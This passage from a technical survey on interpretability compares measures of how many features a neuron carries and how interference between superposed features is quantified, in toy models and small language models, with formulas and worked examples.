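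Multiplying a neuron's whole row by a constant does not change its spread, because the numerator and denominator change by the same factor. Neurons in a ReLU network can therefore be compared by spread without first normalizing their scales. Spread does depend on the scale of the features, however. If a change of units doubles one feature's values, its loading on every neuron halves, and the spreads change even though the network behaves identically. This is harmless in toy models because all features have the same range.

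### Other ways to count

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) examines fifteen formulas for how concentrated a list of numbers is. One of them, which the paper calls kurtosis, is $\sum_j c_j^4/(\sum_j c_j^2)^2$, the reciprocal of spread. The list also includes a count based on a threshold and the entropy of the squared entries, $H = -\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$. We can convert entropy to a number of features by taking $e^H$, which is $q$ for $q$ equal loadings. We can also convert the largest share, $\max_i p_i$, to a number of features by taking its reciprocal.

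These counts agree when all nonzero loadings are equal and lie above the threshold. They differ, for example, when a neuron has one loading of 1 and eight loadings of 1/4. The squared loadings then add up to 1.5, of which the large loading contributes two thirds.

| Measure | Neurons 1 to 4 | Neuron 5 | One loading of 1, eight of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero loadings | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Loadings above 0.3 in size | 4 | 2 | 1 |
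| $e^H$ | 4 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Spread | 4 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 1 / largest share | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |

For the uneven neuron, the answer ranges from 1 to 9. The threshold count is the least stable. Doubling the neuron's input weights and halving its output weights would leave a ReLU network's behaviour unchanged, but the eight small loadings would exceed 0.3 and the count would rise from 1 to 9. Hurley and Rickard object to thresholds because the result depends heavily on the chosen threshold. They also object to counting nonzero entries because noise makes that count meaningless.

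Spread depends mainly on the large loadings, and entropy depends more on the small ones. A neuron with one loading of 1 and a hundred loadings of 1/10 has a spread of 3.96, almost the same as the spread of neurons 1 to 4, but its $e^H$ is 20. Reporting the largest share alongside the spread distinguishes this neuron from neurons 1 to 4, because its largest share is 1/2 and theirs is 1/4.

Hurley and Rickard recommend the Gini index, the only one of the fifteen to meet all six of their criteria. Two of those criteria are unsuitable for counting features. One requires the measure to stay the same when every entry is duplicated, but a neuron with eight equal features should count as more crowded than one with four. The other requires the measure to rise when zeros are added. For $q$ equal loadings in a list of $n$ features, the Gini index is $1 - q/n$, so neuron 1 has an index of 1/3 with the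 six features of the example. Adding 94 features that do not load on it would raise the index to 0.96 but leave its spread at 4.

### From one feature per neuron to many

Elhage and colleagues judged by eye how polysemantic each neuron was, from the stack of its weights, rather than computing a count of this kind. In their model with ten features, five neurons and a ReLU on the hidden layer, the stacks grew in steps as sparsity increased. At moderate sparsity, the three most important features had a neuron each, and the next three shared the other two neurons. At the highest sparsity, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every feature has its own pair, each neuron carries four features.

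Because that model gains nothing from its hidden ReLU, they also trained one that needs it. The inputs range from $-1$ to 1, and the task is to output the absolute value of each:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x), \qquad y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2h+b), \qquad y = |x|.$$

A network without superposition needs two neurons per feature to compute absolute values, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. With six neurons and three features, the trained network used two neurons for each feature. The main experiment had 100 features and only 40 neurons, with each feature 0.8 times as important as the one before.

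Each neuron served a single feature when features were active all the time or 30 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic. At 3 per cent, a small number carried many features of low importance, while the neurons for the most important features mostly remained monosemantic. The number of polysemantic neurons and the height of their stacks kept growing as features became less active, and at 0.1 per cent all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic.

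At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from its primary feature, and the weaker ones come from a mixture. Elhage and colleagues noted that language model neurons often behave similarly, with a clear meaning in their top examples and other meanings at lower activations. The uneven neuron in the table follows this pattern. Its spread of 2.2 falls between the one feature that its strongest activations would suggest and the nine that influence it.

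Input weights alone can give the wrong count of a neuron's features, and so can output weights alone. In one arrangement found in the trained networks, a neuron reads two features with weights 2 and $-1/2$ and writes to their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. The spread of its input weights is about 1.12, which suggests that the neuron serves one feature. The output weights have the same spread, but the other feature dominates. Multiplying each feature's input weight by its output weight gives 1 and $-1$, a spread of 2, so the neuron contributes equally to both absolute values.

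### Counting monosemantic neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, used a score based on a neuron's response to one feature at a time. Let $h_k(e_j)$ be the activation of neuron $k$ when feature $j$ alone is active with value 1. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$r_k = \frac{\max_j h_k(e_j)}{\sum_j \max(0,\,h_k(e_j))}.$$

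They called a neuron monosemantic if $r_k$ exceeded 0.999, and acknowledged that the cut-off was arbitrary.

Unlike spread, this score ignores negative loadings, because a feature that only inhibits a ReLU neuron never activates it. If a ReLU follows neuron 5 of the example, $r_5 = 1$ and the neuron counts as monosemantic, although its spread is 2. Neurons 1 to 4 all have the same spread, but neuron 1, with four positive loadings, scores 1/4, while neurons 2 to 4, with two each, score 1/2.

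The score also takes the neuron's bias into account, which makes a large difference in these models. The network receives a random projection of 512 features into 64 dimensions, and its main task is to recover the features. Suppose a neuron's input weights point along the projected direction of one feature, with a loading of 1 on that feature. The other 511 features then have loadings of either sign with a typical size of about 1/8. The squares of these small loadings add up to about 8, and the neuron's spread is about 59. However, a bias of $-0.5$ cancels nearly all of the small loadings when features appear one at a time, so the neuron responds almost exclusively to its own feature. Spread computed from $W$ alone can therefore make a neuron look far more crowded than its responses to single features suggest. The small loadings still matter when several features are active, because together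 they can push the neuron past its threshold.

Jermyn and colleagues found that changes in training greatly changed the number of monosemantic neurons, often without affecting performance. With 1,024 neurons and about eight active features per input, models trained at different learning rates reached the same loss. At low rates, they had many polysemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999, which the cut-off excluded.

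The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so the researchers tried starting all biases near $-1$, with a small weight decay on the biases to keep neurons from staying inactive. This produced highly monosemantic models at every learning rate, with similar loss. On a version of the absolute-value task, this method alone was not enough to make the models highly monosemantic, and the more monosemantic models had lower loss.

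Adding neurons increased the number of monosemantic ones, but their share of the layer was largest when there were as many neurons as features. Making features more frequent reduced the number of monosemantic neurons, and almost none remained when an average input contained about twice as many active features as the projection had dimensions.

Even the most monosemantic models kept a group of neurons that responded to a large fraction of the features. There were 33 of these neurons with 32 input dimensions, 65 with 64, and 130 with 128. Together they computed a linear approximation of the desired output, which adjusted the model's confidence in the features that the other neurons had detected. These neurons have a very high spread, but they are not a random mixture of unrelated detectors, and their joint function can't be seen in any single row of weights.

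### Sharing without scarcity

Several of these models had twice as many neurons as features and still ended up with mostly polysemantic neurons, which a shortage of neurons cannot explain. A preliminary research report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes one way chance can put two features on the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Its model is the toy autoencoder without a bias, $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx)$, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the absolute values of the hidden activations. Each training input has exactly one active feature. The penalty pushes every loading towards zero at the same rate, while the reconstruction error makes loadings grow in proportion to their size. A loading of feature $i$ therefore grows if its absolute value exceeds $\lambda/(1-\|w_i\|^2)$ and shrinks if it is below that. This threshold rises as $\|w_i\|$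 approaches 1, until only one loading is left. The feature usually ends up on the neuron it was most strongly connected to at the start.

With $m$ neurons, two given features have the same strongest neuron with probability $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}\approx\frac{n^2}{2m}.$$

In half of the collisions, the two loadings have the same sign. Each feature then produces a false reading of the other, and training strengthens the larger loading and removes the smaller one from that neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite, so the false reading is negative and the output ReLU sets it to zero. These collisions don't increase the loss, so they persist. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about $n^2/(4m)$.

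The experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the results agreed well with this formula. The formula predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and about 4 at the largest, where there are sixteen neurons for every feature. The layer would need more than 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number below one.

The final loadings in these experiments were all close to 0, 1 or $-1$, so a neuron with one persistent collision looks like neuron 5 of the example. It has a spread of 2, and each of its features has half a dimension even though other dimensions are free. This mechanism can operate alongside a shortage of neurons, and the paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?* presents the two explanations as compatible.

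The result depends on the training data. If two features with opposite loadings were sometimes active together, they would partly cancel and raise the loss, so training would favor separating them. Unrelated features in real data do co-occur, though perhaps rarely enough for many collisions to remain. The experiments did not vary how often features appear together, so the formula is not a prediction for language models.

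### Codes in the signs of the weights

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) also found features sharing neurons despite no shortage of neurons, in a network trained on inputs with several active features. The network has 16 true-or-false inputs, 16 hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The inputs are divided into eight pairs, such as inputs 3 and 11, and the network must detect whether both inputs in at least one pair are true. Between two and six inputs are true at a time.

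A single neuron can detect a pair by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3+x_{11}-b)$, which for a suitable $b$ is positive only if both inputs are true. Eight neurons would therefore be enough for eight pairs, but the trained network used several neurons to detect each pair. The researchers inferred this from the signs of the weights, without running the network. Among the neurons with positive output weights, the two columns of $W$ that belong to a pair were almost identical. The neurons with positive entries in those columns form the pair's code.

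The code for inputs 3 and 11 consists of neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and the code for inputs 9 and 13 consists of neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. Either pair therefore activates neurons 0 and 6. This overlap does limited harm because it is only partial. If inputs 3 and 9, which are not a pair, are both true, only neurons 0 and 6 have positive weights for both, whereas inputs 3 and 11 share all six neurons of their code. Neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four pairs, so it has eight features if features are the inputs with positive weights, and four if they are the pairs it helps to detect.

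In neurons with negative output weights, by contrast, the two inputs of a pair tend to have loadings of opposite sign. Such a neuron responds when one input is true without the other, and its response counts against a positive answer. Spread squares the loadings, which removes their signs, so it cannot distinguish a neuron that detects both inputs together from one that detects one input without the other.

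Adler and colleagues suggest, without proof, that training finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them than codes with one neuron per pair, which makes gradient descent more likely to reach an overlapping code and stay there. This hypothesis would fit the results of Jermyn and colleagues, whose models reached equal losses with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons.

The codes in $W$ contain enough information to reconstruct the task by showing which inputs belong together, if we know what each column stands for. For each column of input weights, the researchers took absolute values and found the other column most strongly correlated with it. Across ten random formulas at each of several sizes, this method identified nearly all pairs correctly whenever the network had enough training data to learn its formula well.

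### Knowing the features

All these counts require a list of features and a loading for each, and only toy models provide both. In a language model, a neuron's input weights correspond to coordinates of the residual stream, not to features, so a feature's loading is the dot product of those weights with the feature's direction in the residual stream. Shi and colleagues stress that in trained networks these directions have to be estimated first. Errors in the estimates carry over into the spread.

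Even with perfect directions, a neuron's spread depends on how finely the features are divided. Suppose a neuron responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else. Its spread is 1 if the feature list contains "dog", but 3 if the list contains "poodle", "terrier" and "other dog" instead. Feature dimensionality also depends on the list, because near-duplicate features overlap strongly and lower one another's share.

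The choice of list has a measurable effect in trained language models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard polysemanticity scores, which use activations, to inputs containing words with several meanings. For neurons that scored as polysemantic, about 57 per cent of pairs of activating inputs shared a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money has one feature if the list contains words, and two if it contains meanings.

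## How interference between features is measured

Two neurons with the same number of features can differ in how much those features interfere with one another. In the toy model, each unit of feature $j$'s activity adds $w_i\cdot w_j$ of interference to the reading of feature $i$. A layer with $n$ features has $n(n-1)/2$ of these dot products, and researchers usually summarize them by a total or a maximum.

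The total squared overlap of feature $i$ is

$$T_i = \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 .$$

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $T_i$ is proportional to the variance of the interference before the bias and the ReLU, so it describes the typical size of the error. If the feature directions have length 1, feature dimensionality is $D_i = 1/(1+T_i)$, so $T_i$ carries the same information.

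The coherence of a layer is the largest overlap between any two features, after scaling every direction to a unit vector $u_i$:

$$\mu = \max_{i\neq j}|u_i\cdot u_j| .$$

The coherence $\mu$ limits the worst-case interference in a reading. If the directions have length 1 and $r$ other features are active with values of at most 1, their combined interference cannot exceed $r\mu$.

### The Welch bound

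With more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. Let $U$ be the matrix with columns $u_i$. The squared entries of $U^{T}U$, which are the squared dot products of all pairs, have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues of $UU^{T}$. There are $m$ eigenvalues and they add up to $n$, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at $n^2/m$. Of this sum, $n$ comes from the dot product of each vector with itself. The rest spreads over $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, so the mean squared overlap is at least

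$$\frac{n^2/m-n}{n(n-1)} = \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)} .$$

The largest squared overlap is at least as large as the mean, which gives the Welch bound,

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}} .$$

When $n$ is much larger than $m$, the bound is close to $1/\sqrt m$, so in 4,096 dimensions it is about 1/64. A layer meets the bound exactly only if its directions form a tight frame and every pair has an overlap of the same magnitude. In real spaces this requires $n\le m(m+1)/2$.

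| Arrangement | Mean squared overlap | Lowest possible mean | Coherence | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pentagon | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Six features in five dimensions, all overlaps $-1/5$ | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Five-neuron example | 0.067 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.2 |

The pentagon has the lowest possible mean but does not reach the bound on coherence, because two dimensions allow at most three directions with equal overlaps. The last two rows both have six features in five dimensions and the same average dimensionality, 5/6, but their coherence differs. In the five-neuron example, all the interference is between features 5 and 6, while the other arrangement spreads it thinly over all fifteen pairs.

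### Overlaps in language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) compared the bound with trained networks in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They first trained toy models whose features differed in frequency, and controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay, a training rule that normally shrinks weights. With strong superposition, the more frequent features had directions longer than 1, and their mean squared overlap was close to the Welch value. There were close to $m^2/2$ such features, which is far more than $m$ and about the limit for equal overlaps. Rarer features had shorter directions and larger overlaps, and in some models their mean squared overlap was close to 1.

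Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The output layer of each model has one direction for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. They used tokens as stand-ins for features and scaled each token's direction to length 1. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the width of the model, so the typical size of an overlap fell roughly as $1/\sqrt m$. They described these data as quite noisy and did not fit a line to them.

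Independent random directions have an expected mean squared overlap of exactly $1/m$. When there are many more tokens than dimensions, this is also nearly the lowest possible mean. The trend therefore rules out heavy clustering, which would have raised the mean, but it does not show that training arranged the token directions to reduce interference. There was stronger evidence of such an arrangement in the toy models, where the overlaps of the frequent features mostly varied less than those of random vectors.

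Liu and colleagues also argue that interference explains part of the benefit of larger models. If errors grow with squared overlap, the loss they cause should fall as $1/m$. They fitted a power law to the losses of the four families and found an exponent of $0.91\pm0.04$. The evidence is indirect, because the fit includes a separate constant for each combination of model family and dataset, and wider models in these families also tend to be deeper.

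These measurements concern the residual stream, which the output layer reads, and not neurons.

### Dividing overlap among neurons

In a layer of neurons, each overlap is a sum with one term per neuron:

$$w_i\cdot w_j = \sum_k W_{ki}W_{kj} .$$

It is tempting to charge each neuron with its own terms. Squaring them and adding over all pairs of features gives neuron $k$ the score

$$q_k = \sum_{i<j}(W_{ki}W_{kj})^2 .$$

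In the five-neuron example, neuron 1 has loadings of 1/2 on four features. These form six pairs, each with a term of 1/4, so $q_1 = 6\times\tfrac1{16} = 0.375$. Yet the four features do not overlap, because the terms from neurons 1 to 4 cancel in every pair. Neuron 5 has a single pair with a term of $-1$, so $q_5 = 1$, and no other neuron offsets that term.

The score has little to do with interference, because it depends only on the neuron's own row. Multiplying out gives

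$$q_k = \frac12\Big(\sum_i W_{ki}^2\Big)^2\Big(1-\frac1{s_k}\Big),$$

where $s_k$ is the neuron's spread. Neuron 5 scores higher than neuron 1 only because its squared loadings add up to 2 instead of 1. Without the factor for the length of the row, neuron 1 would score 0.375 and neuron 5 would score 0.25. Length is a poor basis for comparing ReLU neurons because it depends on each neuron's arbitrary scale, and doubling the input weights multiplies $q_k$ by 16.

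One can also divide the actual squared overlap among the neurons. Since $(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 = \sum_k W_{ki}W_{kj}(w_i\cdot w_j)$, neuron $k$ can receive the share $W_{ki}W_{kj}(w_i\cdot w_j)$. The shares of neurons 1 to 4 are then zero for every pair, and neuron 5 has a share of 1. Shares can be negative. For features with directions $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(1,-\tfrac12)$, the overlap is 3/4. The first neuron's share is 3/4 and the second's is $-3/16$, because its term reduces the overlap.

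A neuron with a share of zero can still affect interference. If we remove neuron 1 from the example, each of the six pairs loses a term of 1/4, so its overlap falls from 0 to $-1/4$. The four directions now lie in three dimensions and form a tetrahedron, and each feature's dimensionality drops from 1 to 3/4.

| Score | Each of neurons 1 to 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Own squared terms, $q_k$ | 0.375 | 1 |
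| Share of the actual squared overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Change in squared overlap if removed, summed over pairs | $+0.375$ | $-1$ |

The removal score is also easy to misread, because removing neuron 5 eliminates the overlap between features 5 and 6 only by eliminating both features. These three scores are illustrations, not established measures, but they show that the overlaps in a layer do not determine a unique amount of interference for each neuron.

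Removing neurons with the same removal score can affect the output differently. If feature 1 alone is active with value 1 and neuron 1 is missing, the readings of features 2, 3 and 4 are all $-1/4$, and the output ReLU sets them to zero. If neuron 2 is missing instead, the readings of features 2 and 4 are $+1/4$, and the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The squared overlaps are the same in both cases.

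### Signs

A measure that squares overlaps cannot distinguish interference that a ReLU removes from interference that it leaves in place. One alternative is to sum the signed overlaps. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) did this for toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Some of the models were trained partly on inputs with small perturbations chosen to increase the loss. These models dropped more features than the normally trained models did, and the features they kept tended to have a total near $-1$. Elimadi interpreted this value as a sign of antipodal pairs.

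But many other arrangements also give a total of $-1$. If a set of unit vectors sums to zero, each $u_i$ has a dot product of 0 with the sum and 1 with itself, so its overlaps with the others add up to $-1$. This holds for the triangle and the pentagon as well as for antipodal pairs. Overlaps of opposite sign also cancel in a signed total. A feature with overlaps of $+1/2$ and $-1/2$ has a total of zero, the same as a feature with no overlaps, even though the positive overlap can cause a false reading when the feature it overlaps with is active alone.

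### Interference that helps

Even positive overlap can be useful if features tend to occur together. Suppose two features always have the same value, and a single neuron carries both with loadings of $1/\sqrt2$. The reading of feature 1 is $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$, which equals $x_1$ on every input. The reading therefore has no error, even though the overlap is 1/2 and each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2, as in an antipodal pair.

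Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. If a linear autoencoder reconstructs feature $i$ exactly, signal and interference must add up to $x_i$. The signal is $\|w_i\|^2x_i$, so the interference is $(1-\|w_i\|^2)\,x_i$, which is proportional to the feature. A linear model achieves exact reconstruction when the features vary along no more than $m$ independent directions, and it then projects the data onto their principal components. Real data satisfy this condition only approximately, and the remaining error behaves like ordinary interference. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove part of this error.

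To study realistic correlations, the researchers trained autoencoders to reconstruct which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, occurred in passages from Wikipedia. With 1,000 hidden dimensions, the directions of the twelve months formed a circle, matching how the months co-occurred in the text. The direction for "Christmas" pointed towards the months it occurred with, so "December" helped to reconstruct it. If a passage mentioned all the months, their contributions to the output for "Christmas" largely cancelled out.

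How much a model uses this mechanism depends on its size and training. An autoencoder with an output ReLU, trained on twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in antipodal pairs when it had six to ten. In the autoencoders trained on Wikipedia, related words formed clear clusters with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800, but weight decay strengthened the clusters again. Prieto and colleagues' explanation is that weight decay favors projecting the features onto $m$ dimensions because this needs smaller weights. The projection needs a $\|W\|_F^2$ of only $m$, whereas keeping every direction near length 1 and relying on the ReLU makes it about equal to the number of features represented.

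Language models usually train with weight decay on text full of correlated features. Large overlaps in their weights may therefore reflect features that occur together in the text, and are not necessarily harmful interference.

### Weighting overlaps by how features occur

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that combines overlap with data. They study sparse autoencoders, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i\ge 0$ is its strength on the current input. For directions of length 1, the effective interference between features $i$ and $j$ is

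$$I_{ij} = (d_i\cdot d_j)\,E[z_iz_j] = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij} .$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap, $\pi_{ij}$ is the probability that both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths when they are. Two features that are never active together have no effective interference, however large their overlap. In the five-neuron example, features 5 and 6 have an overlap of $-1$. If each is active on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the other and always with strength 1, their effective interference is $-0.0025$.

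The formula comes from multiplying out the squared length of the reconstruction, $\sum_i z_i d_i$. The average squared length equals the sum of what the features would contribute alone, plus $I_{ij}$ for every ordered pair. Costa and Tolooshams call positive values constructive because they lengthen the reconstruction, and negative values destructive. They stress that neither sign implies a benefit or a harm, whereas Prieto and colleagues use "constructive" only for interference that makes readings more accurate.

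The weighting matters because most pairs of features are rarely active together. The main experiments used sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, with about 40 active at a time. If 40 features are active on every input, the average pair is active together on about six inputs in a million. A plain average of squared overlaps gives such pairs the same weight as pairs that are often active together.

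During training, the average squared overlap rose while the squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Training thus reduced overlap mainly between features that were active together. Costa and Tolooshams show why in a simplified case with two active features, where the encoder has no bias and reads each feature along the same unit direction that the decoder uses to write it. When an input activates both features, a small gradient step pushes their directions towards a right angle. This push is absent if the features are never active together.

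With more freedom, an autoencoder can tolerate overlaps instead of removing them. If the encoder has a bias for each feature, the theory predicts

$$b_i = -\sum_{j\neq i}\rho_{ij}\,E[z_j\mid z_i>0],$$

which subtracts the average interference present when feature $i$ is active. The learned biases were close to this prediction. The encoder can also scale down its response to a feature, or read it along a direction different from the one the decoder uses. In autoencoders with separate encoder directions, features that were often strongly active together tended to have positive overlaps, yet the dot product of one feature's encoder direction with the other's decoder direction stayed near zero. The overlap therefore hardly disturbed the readings. A measure based on $w_i\cdot w_j$ assumes that later layers read a feature along the direction in which it is written, and it can overstate interference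 if they don't.

In the autoencoders with separate encoders, constructive and destructive interference together amounted to about 40 to 50 per cent of the reconstruction's average squared length. Net interference was between 15 and 25 per cent because the two partly cancelled. They cancelled more fully in the most constrained autoencoders, so a small net value did not mean that features barely interacted.

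Measuring effective interference requires running the model, because the weights do not contain $\pi_{ij}$ or $M_{ij}$. The result also depends on how the particular autoencoder divides the features. Like plain overlap, effective interference is defined for pairs of features and does not give a score for a single neuron.

### One reading and many readings

A layer can read almost every feature accurately and still make an error on almost every input, because it reads so many features at once. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, work out the difference between per-feature and per-input error for features that have random directions and are either on or off. Suppose $r$ features are active in $m$ dimensions. The squared overlap of a random pair averages $1/m$, and the overlaps have random signs, so the interference in one reading is typically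 about $\sqrt{r/m}$. With 40 active features and 4,000 dimensions, this is 0.1, compared with a signal of about 1.

If there are 100,000 features, however, the largest reading among the inactive ones is more than four times as large as a typical one, between 0.4 and 0.5. The lowest reading among the active features is about 0.8, so a threshold can still separate the two groups. With only 1,000 dimensions, the typical error is 0.2, which seems tolerable for a single reading. But the largest false reading is now near 0.9 and the lowest true one below 0.6, so no common threshold works. For $n$ features, Li and colleagues place the transition at about

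$$m = r\big(\sqrt{2\ln r}+\sqrt{2\ln(n-r)}\big)^2 ,$$

where the two square roots correspond to the extreme readings of active and inactive features. For the numbers above, this is roughly 2,000 dimensions.

"Few errors" can mean different things when outputs share readings. Li and colleagues consider a layer that must report, for every pair of features, whether both are active. Making the expected number of wrong outputs approach zero can take up to twice as many dimensions as making all outputs correct with high probability. This is because one unusually large reading is used for many pairs and can make them all wrong together. Such readings are rare, but they cause so many errors that they dominate the average. In one simulation with an extremely large number of features, all outputs were correct on each of 4,096 random draws, although the expected number of errors was about $2.8\times10^{19}$.

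If someone chooses the active features to cause as much interference as possible, their contributions can add up in the same direction, so interference grows in proportion to $r$ instead of $\sqrt r$. For detecting pairs, when $r$ is small compared with the number of features, the required width grows as $r^2\ln n$ instead of $r\ln n$. Coherence limits interference on every input, including these. With 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, the Welch bound is about 0.015, so even the best possible arrangement guarantees only that interference from 40 active features is at most about 0.6, six times the typical value. Coherence is therefore useful for studying deliberately chosen inputs but greatly overestimates interference on ordinary ones.

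These calculations assume random directions, which training does not produce. The formulas indicate scale rather than give predictions for a particular model.

### Connections between features

Overlap also affects how a network appears to connect its features. In the toy model, $W^{T}W$ acts as a matrix of connections from input features to output features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls the entries of this matrix virtual weights. The task requires each feature to connect only to itself. The other connections arise because the features share dimensions, and the paper calls them interference weights.

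They describe two ways to define interference weights more generally. One compares the observed weights with the ideal weights a network would have if it did not need to compress its features. The other removes a single virtual weight and measures how the loss changes. If the loss falls or stays the same, the weight was not helping. In the five-neuron example, the connection from feature 6 to feature 5 has a weight of $-1$. Removing it changes nothing when only feature 6 is active, but corrects the reading of feature 5 from 0 to 1 when both features are active with value 1. If each feature is independently active with probability $p$, removing the weight lowers the expected squared error by $p^2$, so it is an interference weight under the second definition.

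Olah and colleagues trained two toy models, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In such models, the useful weights are also larger than the interference weights, so a threshold on size would be enough to identify them. The researchers therefore built a harder case with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a task that required connections between different features. In this case, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size.

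In another experiment, two groups of features never occurred together. Weights between the groups varied more than weights within a group, and some were very large and negative. This is consistent with effective interference, since overlap between features that never occur together is harmless.

Measuring the loss for every virtual weight takes too much compute in a large model, so the authors also tested indicators that are easier to compute, such as a weight's size and its average effect on the feature it connects to. These worked better at finding the weights with the largest benefit than at finding all the useful ones. They present all of these results as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them.

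In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the idea to a one-layer language model with a width of 256, 1,024 MLP neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. To avoid polysemantic neurons, they trained a transcoder, a sparse model that reproduces a layer's output from its input through a large dictionary of features. They then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, and those that control attention. There are about 331 million virtual weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model.

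They gave each weight two scores. Its effectiveness measures how much the model's predictions would change without it. For a weight $w$ that connects a source with activation $s$ to the output for token $j$, this is

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,E\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model assigns to the token. A large weight can have almost no effect if the source is rarely active, or if the model considers the token nearly impossible whenever it is. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed. A negative value means that the weight does harm.

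Their main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes correctly by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only increase the loss there. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model suppress the token. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. Both ends of these connections are tokens, so the result does not depend on whether the transcoder found the right features.

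A weight's size alone does not show whether it is helpful or misleading. One feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on tokens that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are on tokens in Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful.

Across the model, almost all of the most effective weights were helpful. In each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of all virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, from 3.38, and removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss considerably more.

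Interference was common but did little harm in total. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, about 48 per cent were helpful on average, 13 per cent had no effect, and the rest were harmful on average, though many of these averages were too close to zero for their sign to be certain. The total benefit of the helpful weights was about thirteen times the total harm of the harmful ones. About 2.4 per cent of the weights accounted for 90 per cent of the benefit, and nearly 14 per cent accounted for 99 per cent.

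Even 2.4 per cent of 331 million is about 8 million weights, more than the original model has parameters. The researchers suspect that a better way of ranking the weights would not change this much, but that a different set of features might give a sparser description. Several transcoder features were still polysemantic, so part of the remaining density may come from the dictionary. Unlike a measure based only on weights, the scores also require text. The researchers used about 537 million tokens to estimate effectiveness and a billion to estimate helpfulness for the random sample.

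## Measuring neurons in trained language models

In a trained language model, $W$ is unknown because there is no list of features. To measure crowding, researchers have looked for a sign of it that doesn't require a list, used the model's vocabulary as the list, or learned a list from the model's activations.

### A large norm and a negative bias

The earliest of these attempts, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), did not use a list. It proposed that neurons involved in superposition should have long input weight vectors and large negative biases, a prediction derived from a small case of the toy model.

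Suppose that exactly one of $n$ features is active at a time, always with value 1. Two-word phrases such as "social security" behave like this, because at most one of them can end at any given word. Place the feature directions evenly around a circle of radius $\alpha$ in two dimensions. If feature $i$ is active, the reading of feature $j$ is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi(i-j)}{n}+b\Big).$$

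This should be 1 for $j=i$ and 0 for every other feature. The two neighbours on the circle overlap most with feature $i$, so it is enough to bring their readings down to zero. This gives $\alpha^2+b=1$ and $\alpha^2\cos(2\pi/n)+b=0$, and therefore

$$\alpha^2=\frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)},\qquad b=-\frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)}.$$

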